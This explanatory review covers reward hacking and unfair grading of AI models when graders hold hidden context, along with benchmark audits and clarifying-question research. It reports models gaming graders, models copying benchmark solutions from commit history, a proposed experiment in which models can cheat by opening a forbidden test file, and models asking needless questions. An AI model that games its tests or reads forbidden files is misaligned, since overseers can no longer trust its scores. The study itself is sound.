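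Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because human raters with limited time can't check every answer against a long text. They added that earlier studies had also used judges who hadn't read the whole story, and that many companies still train models on shortened texts. The critics responded that the judges in the earlier studies had other help in telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the paper mentioned neither choice.

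The reply is reasonable for the reward model, since busy raters often don't read the source, but much weaker for the model in training. If a model can't work out the right answer, an experiment can't show whether it would otherwise give that answer or a persuasive one.

The critics then repeated the experiment, but gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and made some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. This looks like strong evidence that the missing story caused the reward hacking.

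Another of the critics' runs undermines that conclusion. They kept the newer model and the other changes, but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text does explain why the model failed to learn the right answers. But reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. In their summary, the critics attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than this run supports. They also tested only one of the paper's settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

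The dispute is only indirectly about hidden context in any case, because this reward model knew too little rather than too much.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out whether unfair hidden criteria cause reward hacking, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on the same coding tasks and change only what the tasks leave out. Since the argument depends on whether the model can find the missing information, the experiment should vary that too:

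| | No way to find the tests | A forbidden file contains the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks state every tested requirement | Copy A | Copy B |
| A fifth of tasks omit a requirement | Copy C | Copy D |

The instructions must clearly forbid the model to open the file, because otherwise reading it would be good research. Copies B and D can both cheat by opening it, but D has no other reliable way to pass a fifth of its tasks.

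After training, the researchers would give all four copies new tasks that state every requirement. They could measure how often each copy looks for the grader, how often it cheats on Zhong and colleagues' problems, and how strongly it sides with the grader on Højmark and colleagues' measure. If unfair requirements encourage reward hacking, D should do worse than B on these measures. If optimization in general causes it, B and D should score about the same. Comparing C with A would show whether a requirement that a model can only guess does any harm.

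C and D would often fail with working code, so another possible explanation is that any undeserved failure makes a model look for shortcuts. To help to test this, a fifth copy would get fully stated tasks and the forbidden file, but the grader would fail its working programs at random, about as often as the omitted requirements make D's fail. If this copy behaved like D, the cause would be unreliable grades and not hidden requirements as such. Each version would need several training runs. The researchers should compare copies that have become equally good at programming, because a copy that often fails unfairly will probably learn more slowly.

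Some of the tools already exist. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers plant a known bias in an AI judge and study how it triggers reward hacking during training. They could plant an unstated requirement in the same way. If D were no worse than B, developers who want less reward hacking would do better to keep models from accessing the tests than to rewrite the tasks, although fairness would still be a reason to rewrite them.

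## Does giving the model and the grader the same information solve the problem?

Context-matched grading means arranging that the grader judges with the same information the model had. The obvious way is to tell the model what the grader knows. A developer can also keep the information from the grader, delay it, or stop the grade from depending on it. For the dessert request, the options look like this:

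| Remedy | What happens to the dessert request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model | The request now says that a guest has a nut allergy | Somebody has to find the missing fact and write it down |
| Keep it from the grader | The rater sees only the request and the suggested dessert | She may miss real errors |
| Score first, reveal later | The rater commits to a score, then learns about the guest and adds comments | Grading takes two stages |
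| Average over contexts | The rater scores the cake for a party with an allergic guest and for one without, and the developer weights the two scores | Each answer needs several grades, and somebody has to estimate the odds |
| Drop the task | The developer deletes the request because no competent host could have passed | Review is expensive, and useful tasks may go too |

Only the first remedy gets the allergic guest a better dessert tonight. The others just make the grade fairer.

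### Giving both sides the same files

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of professional work that OpenAI built on this principle. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and the model must produce work such as a report or a slide deck. For the 220 public tasks, other experts from the same occupation see the request and the reference files, then rank unlabelled work by models and people.

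A reviewer from each task's occupation also had to confirm that a colleague could do the task with the context provided. Even so, the experts who graded the public tasks rated about 8% of them as underspecified.

This kind of grading is slow. Each model attempted each public task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, at an average of over an hour each. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so they sometimes disagreed even though they had the same files.

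Giving the model and the grader the same information also doesn't guarantee that the human competitor had only that information. The task's author produced the human work, and may have remembered things about the original job that the request leaves out. If those details made her report suit the client better, the graders could prefer it without knowing why. Patwardhan and colleagues limited this risk by excluding tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people. That makes the grading fairer but leaves out much of what makes office work difficult.

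### Does a complete request still test understanding?

One objection to complete requests is that real ones are incomplete, and working out what the client wants is part of a professional's skill. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the effect of cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with the shorter requests, and the researchers say it struggled to work out the missing context.

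They don't say whether those graders saw the short request or the original, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the graders saw the original, they could have marked GPT-5 down for not following formatting instructions it was never given. Failing to find a figure in a spreadsheet it was given, however, is a real mistake whichever request the graders saw. Having one group of experts grade the work with the short request and another group with the original would show how much of the drop came from the missing instructions.

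The objection is right that somebody should test whether models can infer what people want, but that doesn't mean every task should test it by accident. A benchmark can report separate scores for complete requests and for requests with deliberate gaps, as long as the model has a fair way to fill the gaps. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) takes 75 coding tasks that originally came with full instructions and gives the requirements to a simulated user, who introduces the work over several turns. The model no longer starts with all the information, but it can still get the rest.

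### Writing the tests' demands into the task

SWE-Bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench Verified, was a large attempt to fix coding tasks by giving the model more information. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro and then abandoned it. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scale AI wrote the tasks. People rewrote the available issues, commit messages and discussions as a clear problem statement, then added a list of requirements based on the original solution and the tests. For example, if a test checks for an exact error message, a requirement gives that message. Where the tests call new functions or classes, an "interface" section gives their names and locations. Reviewers also removed tests that were too broad or irrelevant.

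One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. The model has to make the site look up a book on Google Books when Amazon has no record of it. The requirements name the function to write, stage_from_google_books, and specify that it should log a warning and save nothing if Google returns more than one match. With a section like this, the working fixes that failed pylint-4551 would have passed.

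With the additions, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. With only the problem statement, they solved 8.4% and 8.2%, about two-thirds fewer. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. That is probably much of the explanation, but the requirements also list cases that a careless programmer would miss, such as the multiple matches on Google Books, so some of the extra failures were presumably real mistakes. A maintainer would have to read the failed patches to tell which ones.

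The audits of 2026 suggest that the additions were not enough. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were still broken, and hidden demands probably affect somewhat under a quarter of the whole set. The engineers in that audit judged each task before seeing the AI agents' analysis, so they weren't just repeating it. "Not broken" was never their most common verdict on a flagged task.

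Some added instructions were also wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library in which the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. This was worse than giving no instruction, because a model that followed the description was sure to fail a test it might have passed by guessing.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks published on LessWrong, found a task whose buggy tests required the operator "is not one of" to return false for a value that was not on the list. A commenter who had audited the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, close to OpenAI's figures for hidden demands.

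Despite these faults, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models must have passed some of the faulty tasks, because 80.3% would be impossible if nearly a quarter of the tasks had demands that no model could meet. Models may have guessed some demands and remembered others. The Decoder reports that some models had also copied the solution from a project's commit history, which led the analytics firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark from its coding index in June.

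### When the instructions give away the answer

A developer who adds details to make a task fair can easily add too many. The LessWrong audit calls this "requirements inflation". Many requirements sections described parts of the original solution that the tests never checked, so the model got design help that fair grading didn't require.

The prompt should supply the missing facts but leave the reasoning to the model. In the dessert request, "One guest has a nut allergy" does this. "Avoid almonds" does part of the reasoning for the model, and "suggest a fruit salad" does all of it. For code, a developer can check each line added to the prompt by asking whether a correct solution that ignored it would fail the tests. If the solution would pass, the developer can remove the line.

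Changing the test is often better, such as by checking the finished diagram in pylint-4551. This takes more work than adding a sentence, because the programmer has to think about solutions unlike the original, but it lets the model design its own solution.

### Throwing tasks out

Removing bad tasks, rather than repairing them, can still leave many in place. OpenAI removed bad tasks to create SWE-bench Verified, but its later audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500 problems it had kept.

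Reviewers may miss a task's faults because they have seen its solution. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers could see the original solution when they judged whether the request was clear enough, and a function name looks more natural to someone who has just read it. The surest check is to have a competent person who hasn't seen the solution attempt the task, but this is expensive. Professionals take nearly seven hours on average to complete one of *GDPval*'s 220 public tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues value that time at $361 in wages, so one attempt at every task would cost about $79,000. Checking a random sample would be much cheaper and would at least show how common the problem is.

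Removing tasks can also make a benchmark less realistic. AI models classified more than half of the requests examined by Malaviya and colleagues as needing more context. A developer who deleted them all would be left with only the requests that users had explained well. It makes more sense to delete tasks where the grade depends on a specific missing fact, and keep vague requests that several answers could satisfy.

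### Telling the grader less, or telling her later

If the model can't have the information, the grader can work without it too. But the grader may then miss real errors or see errors that aren't there, as the AI judge did when it had to check news summaries without the articles.

The grader still needs any article the model summarized, because withholding it would create a new mismatch. She should also use general knowledge that a competent model should have. For example, she should know that marzipan contains almonds and mark down an answer that calls it nut-free, even if the request didn't mention almonds. But she shouldn't have the guest list for tonight's party if the model wasn't given it.

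Some information helps a grader check facts but can also lead it to penalize the model for missing something it was never told. For example, a customer's medical file might show that an answer contains a factual error and also reveal an allergy the customer never mentioned. A developer could use two graders, one that checks the answer's factual claims against the file and another that sees only the request and judges whether the advice was sensible. The extra grader costs money, and someone still has to keep the first grader from counting the unmentioned allergy as a factual error in the answer.

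Alternatively, one grader can do both jobs in order. She reads the request and the answer, records a score that she can't change, and only then learns about the guest and scores the answer again. The developer uses the first score to train or rank the model, and the second to see how well the answer served this user. If the two scores often differ a lot on a certain kind of request, the missing information matters there, and the developer should consider giving it to the model.

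This order should work better than asking people to forget what they already know, which they do badly. It is easy to arrange with an AI judge, since a new conversation contains nothing from the last one. It doesn't help a rater who wrote the request herself and knew about the allergy from the start, so she would have to pass the answer to somebody else. Nobody seems to have tested the two-stage method on people who grade AI answers, so the case for it depends on experiments on hindsight and outcome bias.

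### Reward models that read the context

Pitis and colleagues trained a reward model to read a description of the context as well as the request and the answer. To test it, they built a dataset in which each request came with two answers and two contexts, and the better answer depended on the context. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better answer is the one about nutrition and history if the student is on a nutrition course, and the one about the food industry if the student is entering a business competition. A judge that isn't given the context should be right half the time.

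The researchers expressed the context either as a short criterion or as a longer story about the user. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer:

| Judge | No context | Criterion | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, before the new training | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| The same model, after the new training | 51% | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |

These gains are larger than a developer should expect in practice. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data under instructions meant to make the right choice clear, and the model had been trained on similar examples. On a separate dataset, context still raised its accuracy substantially, from 52% to 79%.

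Judges sometimes ignored the context they were given. In one test, Pitis and colleagues told them that the user wanted bad examples and that poor answers should score higher. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B Instruct still chose the answer people would normally prefer in 87% of cases, compared with 31% for GPT-4 Turbo. A developer who adds context to the judge's prompt should therefore check that changing the context changes the verdict.

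Writing a new context for every request is slow, but one description of a user can cover many requests. The researchers simulated five users and had GPT-4 Turbo infer each one's profile from examples of their choices. The trained reward model's accuracy rose from 53% with no profile to 64% with a profile based on two examples and 76% with one based on 32. It reached 80% with the users' true profiles. A user profile still won't include details specific to one request, such as who is coming to dinner.

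Giving the context to the reward model solves only part of the problem. If the answering model doesn't get the same context, training still rewards it for stating facts it wasn't given. Many chatbots can now save "memories" of earlier conversations, so a developer could give the same memories to both models.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 87 people and their own ChatGPT requests. For each request, an AI model wrote one answer using nine facts about the user and another without them. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer that used the facts 39% of the time and the other answer 42% of the time, with the rest ties. When the instructions encouraged more personal detail, people preferred the answer that used the facts 35% of the time and the other answer 49% of the time. The researchers had picked requests where the facts changed the answer most, so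 these figures don't describe everyday use, but they show that a relevant-looking fact about a user can make an answer worse in that user's opinion.

AI graders with access to the same memories failed to detect this. In comparisons where people had a strong preference, they chose the memory-based answer 45% of the time, while a GPT-5.2 judge chose it 67% of the time and a standard reward model 81%. Giving the memories to that reward model lowered its accuracy from 58.8% to 52.9%, below the 55% it would have scored by always choosing the answer without memories. The graders seem to have rewarded any use of personal information. A rater told about a guest's allergy could make the same mistake by rewarding a dessert suggestion for mentioning allergies at length.

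Training on people's own choices helped. A small model that used features such as how relevant the memories were and whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people it hadn't seen before. That may be near the limit, because when ten participants repeated the task three days later, they stuck to their strong preferences only 74% of the time. The test used only 291 comparisons, though, and the model's two heaviest weights reflected people's tendency to prefer longer answers and answers with more headings, which has nothing to do with memory. Without the memory features, accuracy was 67%.

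### Averaging over contexts that somebody imagined

When nobody knows the user's situation, a grader can judge the answer in several possible situations. Pitis and colleagues define an answer's overall value as the average of its values across the contexts that could lie behind the request. With enough numerical grades, training approaches the same average. Calculating it directly gives a fair grade for a single answer, but requires grading that answer once per context.

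The contexts might be unrealistic, however, and so might the odds. Pitis and colleagues prove a bound that separates two sources of error. Let p(z | x) be the probability of context z given the request x, let Δ_z be how much better cake is than fruit salad in that context, and mark the grader's estimates with a hat. Then the error in the overall comparison is at most

Σ_z p(z | x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|

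The first sum comes from misjudging the desserts within a context, and the second from misjudging how likely each context is. Cake is 0.3 better than fruit salad without an allergy and 0.7 worse with one. Suppose the rater knows this, so the first sum is zero, but thinks that 40% of parties have an allergic guest when the true figure is 20%. The second sum is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.2, which turns cake's true lead of 0.1 into a deficit of 0.1, so the rater wrongly prefers fruit salad.

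Some evidence suggests that invented contexts are a weak substitute for real ones. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 real conversations in which people had chosen between two answers, and asked GPT-4 to suggest a likely context for each. Adding these contexts raised the trained reward model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy was 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen and inferred a context from that choice. That accuracy isn't achievable in practice, because the context was based on the choice the reward model had to predict. But it suggests that the reward model could use a good context and that GPT-4's guesses often weren't good. GPT-4 guessed only one context per conversation, so averaging over several might have worked better.

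A developer can reduce the problem by estimating the odds from data on real users, such as a survey of how many hosts have an allergic guest. The estimate can be rough. Because the break-even point is 30%, a rater who knows only that the chance of an allergy is between 10% and 25% can still grade with confidence. If the plausible range is 10% to 50%, the rater should count the two desserts as a tie. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which gives each answer a range of scores, doesn't require invented contexts, but it also doesn't show which missing fact caused the spread.

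### Checking one grade

Someone who suspects that a particular grade is unfair can check it in five steps. Suppose the rater has failed the almond cake.

1. **Write down what the model had.** It had one sentence asking for a dessert for a dinner party. It had no files or notes about the host, and no chance to ask a question.
2. **Find what the grade depends on that isn't there.** The rater failed the cake because a guest has a nut allergy. If she had failed it because the recipe left out the eggs, the check would stop here and the fail would stand.
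3. **Ask whether the model could have known.** Nothing in the request points to an allergy. Earlier grades could have taught the model that one party in five has an allergic guest, but not that this party does.
4. **Grade the answer again without the missing fact.** Ideally, this is a job for someone who has never heard of the guest. With the values used so far, cake was the better suggestion, by 0.8 to 0.7.
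5. **Decide what to do with the item.** To learn how well the model handles allergies, the developer adds the allergy to the request and has the model answer again. To learn how well it handles bare requests, she replaces the fail with the grade from step 4. If she can do neither, she drops the item.

The result depends on how badly the almond cake would harm the guest. If it would put her in hospital, its average in step 4 falls far below fruit salad's. Failing the model for suggesting almond cake is then fair, and would be equally fair if nobody at the party had an allergy.

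## Should a model be rewarded for asking about what it was not told?

Suppose almond cake would put an allergic guest in hospital, an outcome valued at −5. Suggesting cake then averages −0.2, so fruit salad is the better suggestion at 0.7. Where the setting allows it, the model can also ask whether any guest has an allergy. Four hosts in five say no and get cake, worth 1. The fifth gets fruit salad, worth 0.7, so the average is 0.94. If answering takes time and patience that the host values at 0.1, asking is worth 0.84. If the host values them at more than 0.24, suggesting fruit salad without asking is better.

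That 0.24 comes entirely from the hosts without an allergic guest. Without asking, a cautious model would suggest fruit salad to everyone, and the question lets it suggest cake to most of them instead. If a failed cake scored 0 instead of −5, the model would suggest cake to everyone without asking. The question would then help only the allergic guests, and would be worth asking only if the penalty for asking were less than 0.14.

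The best choice also depends on how likely a guest is to be allergic. If suggesting cake scores −5 when one is, and asking a question lowers the score by 0.1, asking is best when the chance of an allergic guest is between about 2% and 67%. Below that range the model should suggest cake without asking, and above it fruit salad.

### Why graders prefer a guess

A rater who knows the guests can always think of a better reply than the question. If nobody has an allergy, cake is worth 1 and the question 0.9. If somebody does, fruit salad is worth 0.7 and the question 0.6. The right guess is worth 0.1 more than the question in both cases, even though the question is worth more on average than either dessert. To this rater, the model has delayed the dessert to ask for something she already knows.

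She at least credits the question for the dessert that follows. Many graders see only one reply, and a reply that asks about allergies contains no dessert. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that this makes it hard for raters to judge what a question is worth and can lead them to prefer a complete answer based on an assumption. A rater with no hidden context could make the same mistake.

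*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The other asked about the details first. An AI judge scoring each reply for helpfulness preferred the code. A measure of task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored well above the code only when the researchers simulated the next few turns and graded the result.

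### Scoring the conversation that follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed an early version of this kind of grading. Several people make the same request but mean different things by it. Each answers the model's question, if it asks one, then sees its final answer and says whether it was the one they wanted. The developer ranks the model's possible first replies by how many people got the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer ranks higher.

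In the dessert example, cake satisfies four hosts in five and the question satisfies all five, so the question ranks first. This result depends on the developer counting satisfied hosts before ranking the replies. If each host chose between cake and the question instead, the four without an allergic guest would choose cake, because it avoids the 0.1 penalty for being asked a question. A reward model trained on those choices would favour cake, even though every host had seen the whole conversation. The weakness of counting satisfied hosts is that it ignores the penalty except in a tie, so a question that helped only one host in a hundred would still rank first.

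The researchers tested the method on short factual questions, with AI models playing the users. They trained three small models to ask better questions and compared them with versions trained using a reward model that had learned from 3.8 million preferences between single replies. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of acceptable answers it finds. Scoring the later answer raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points, to between 32.8 and 36.5.

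Some of the benefit of asking may have come from hints in the simulated user's replies. On questions with only one accepted answer, a Llama 2 model that always asked scored 38.3, compared with 25.4 for one that always answered directly. These questions left little to clarify, but the simulated user knew the expected answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained it, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without naming the answer.

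Those models asked a question every time. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained models to choose between asking and answering. These models asked for clarification on about 56% to 61% of the questions and still beat models that always answered by about 3 to 4 points. But they were poor at telling when to ask. The Llama 2 version's choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

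Wu and colleagues use a reward that combines success at the user's goal with an AI judge's rating of the interaction. To account for the user's time, they subtract a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. They report an average gain of 18.5% in task performance, but this is relative to low scores. The trained model solved 13.0% of coding problems and 16.5% of mathematics problems, while the same model solved 11.0% and 12.5% when it was only instructed to ask questions.

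Their study with real people, in which 201 participants wrote documents with an AI assistant, is more encouraging. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original, so questions can save a user more time than they take. The model that was only instructed to ask did worse. It often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it asked the same ones "over and over".

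Training also led to more needless questions on a separate test. The trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. If only one request in ten were ambiguous, a model with those rates would ask roughly five needless questions for every useful one.

### Does preference training make models ask less?

It's plausible that training on single-reply preferences teaches models not to ask questions, but Zhang, Knox and Choi call this speculation. Their experiments give only indirect evidence, because they concern which question to ask rather than whether to ask one. Single-reply preferences were unreliable for choosing between questions, and training Llama 3 on them gave slightly worse results than no preference training.

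Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o asked about only 15% of ambiguous questions. This fits the theory, but we would see the same result if models already rarely asked before preference training. Giving the same model the same vague requests before and after that training would settle it, and nobody seems to have published such a test. More recent models can ask often when they have an easy way to do so. In one set of agent tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of its runs.

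### Tests that hold back facts

Those tests come from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took tasks with complete instructions, deleted one or two important details, and let agents ask a simulated user who would reveal only what was missing. The table shows results for 100 tasks that involve using software tools. The researchers chose tasks that three of the models could already solve. A model succeeds on a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

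| Model | Complete instructions | Details missing, can't ask | Details missing, can ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking questions made up more than half of the drop in success for GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models, and a little less than half for the two Gemini models, which asked least often. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 needed far more questions.

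Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about its user. When they described the user as a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and asking raised its average progress on the tasks by 16.7 points. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When they described the user as a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The 80 additional questions added only 2.3 points, so a developer who rewards every question will mostly be rewarding the less useful ones.

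A newer benchmark, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), separates different kinds of missing information by removing the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the rules about what the agent may do. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four agent programs on 48 tasks. The agents got no replies to their questions, so the researchers estimated what replies would have achieved by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the task with nothing removed.

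| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both | Did both, if users had replied (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last row is a clear case of grading on hidden context. Agents finished as many tasks as before, but every finished task was graded a failure because the agent had broken a rule it never received. Since every system failed every time, a competent agent probably couldn't have inferred most of the rules. Some of the failures may still be fair, because a careful agent might suspect that it shouldn't open a file of passwords.

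Agents also seldom asked about missing rules, which is why the estimate for that row barely rises. An agent can tell when it has no goal, but it can carry on without rules and not notice that they are missing. Rewarding questions won't help much if the model doesn't realize there is anything to ask.

The benchmark also shows how much a ranking can depend on whether questions count. An agent program called NullClaw asked questions in about 27% of runs with incomplete instructions, while the other three programs asked in roughly 9% to 11%. NullClaw was 2.3 points behind Codex, OpenAI's program, on the observed results, because an agent that stops to ask hasn't finished the task, but 6.4 points ahead on the estimates. The models ranked in the same order on both. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest observed average with incomplete instructions, at 24.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two best models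 with complete instructions, averaged 17.0%.

An agent can sometimes find the missing detail without asking. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between details that an agent can infer from the user's history and details that only the user knows. When agents had a separate phase for asking questions, they succeeded more often, but a smaller share of their questions were necessary.

### Giving marks for the question itself

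HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades a single reply, and its rubrics can give the model points for a good question that nobody will answer. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians helped to develop the benchmark, which has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics. One of its seven themes is context-seeking, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes as noticing that important clinical details are missing and asking for them.

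Rewarding a model for asking questions is inexpensive and doesn't require a simulated user, but a physician has to decide in advance which questions deserve points. A model could also collect points by asking about everything. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has a sensible safeguard against this. Before scoring, graders separate essential questions from merely useful ones. A model gets credit for an essential question even if the patient can't answer it, and the rubric discourages unnecessary questions.

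Recent HealthBench scores leave plenty of room for improvement. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. Five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K2.6, tied for first with 61% to 63% of the available points. The researchers did not report context-seeking separately, so the scores don't show how much of the shortfall comes from failing to ask. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* describes context-seeking as unreliable in 2025 models.

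### Admitting uncertainty

A model that lacks a fact can also say that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common grading methods discourage this. If a right answer gets 1 point and everything else gets 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, while "I don't know" and a request for clarification both score 0. Always guessing therefore gives the highest expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded this way, including SWE-bench.

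Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The instructions set a confidence target t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a target of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, so almond cake, which is right at 80% of parties, is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. At a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points and cake is worth −1, so the model should abstain.

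In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues call a test with stated penalties an "open rubric". Stating the penalty makes the grading fairer, because otherwise the model has to guess how cautious the grader wants it to be.

The argument shows that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but not how much of models' guessing it causes. That depends on how closely developers' training follows the benchmarks. A penalty for mistakes also doesn't determine what a model should do about a fact that only the user knows. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They say their definition of an error doesn't cover such cases, and suggest extending it to "hidden context".

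A grading scheme that treats a useful question as a form of abstaining will undervalue it. Abstaining makes sense when nobody in the conversation has the answer, as when someone asks for a stranger's birthday and the model doesn't know it. But the host knows who is coming to dinner, so the model can ask her. "I don't know what you should serve" is worth 0 to her, plain fruit salad is worth 0.7, and a question is worth 0.84.

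### Stating an assumption instead

The model could also suggest almond cake and add that the host should make fruit salad if anyone has a nut allergy. If she follows this advice, and reading the extra sentence lowers the reply's value by 0.02, the reply is worth 0.92, which is better than asking. But she might overlook the sentence. If the cake would put an allergic guest in hospital, asking is better when more than about 7% of hosts with such a guest overlook it. If the guest would only go without dessert, asking is better only when more than about 57% do.

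Answering separately for each possibility works well when there are only a few and the answer is short. A model can't write a separate business plan for every budget, country and type of customer. It can choose the most likely combination, say what it has assumed and let the user correct it, which is better than leaving her to discover the assumption later. A grader who judges on the information available to the model should ask whether the assumption was reasonable and easy to see, even if it turns out to be false.

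A model can both ask questions and answer under assumptions. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives a prompt that tells a model to ask focused questions when a missing fact could change the answer, and to offer guidance under explicit assumptions where possible. All four models tested with this prompt scored higher on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical work, even after adjusting for length. The prompt also tells models to check requests for mistaken premises, so questions and assumptions may not explain the whole gain. The developers used the prompt to produce training examples.

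Simply telling a model to ask clarifying questions may not be enough. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites earlier research in which such an instruction made models perform worse. The KMed prompt is more specific about when to ask, and has the model give the user something useful in the meantime.

Assumptions are especially useful to agents that work alone. An agent that asks a question at midnight may wait until morning for a reply, and the delay can do more harm than a wrong guess about the format of a report. But if the agent deletes the wrong files, a note explaining its assumption won't restore them. Huang and colleagues recommend asking before any action that depends on the missing information. The agent can meanwhile do the work that doesn't depend on it, and make assumptions where a mistake would be easy to undo. A grader who checks only whether the agent finished the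 task by morning would fail it for waiting for an answer before deleting files, which would teach it to guess.
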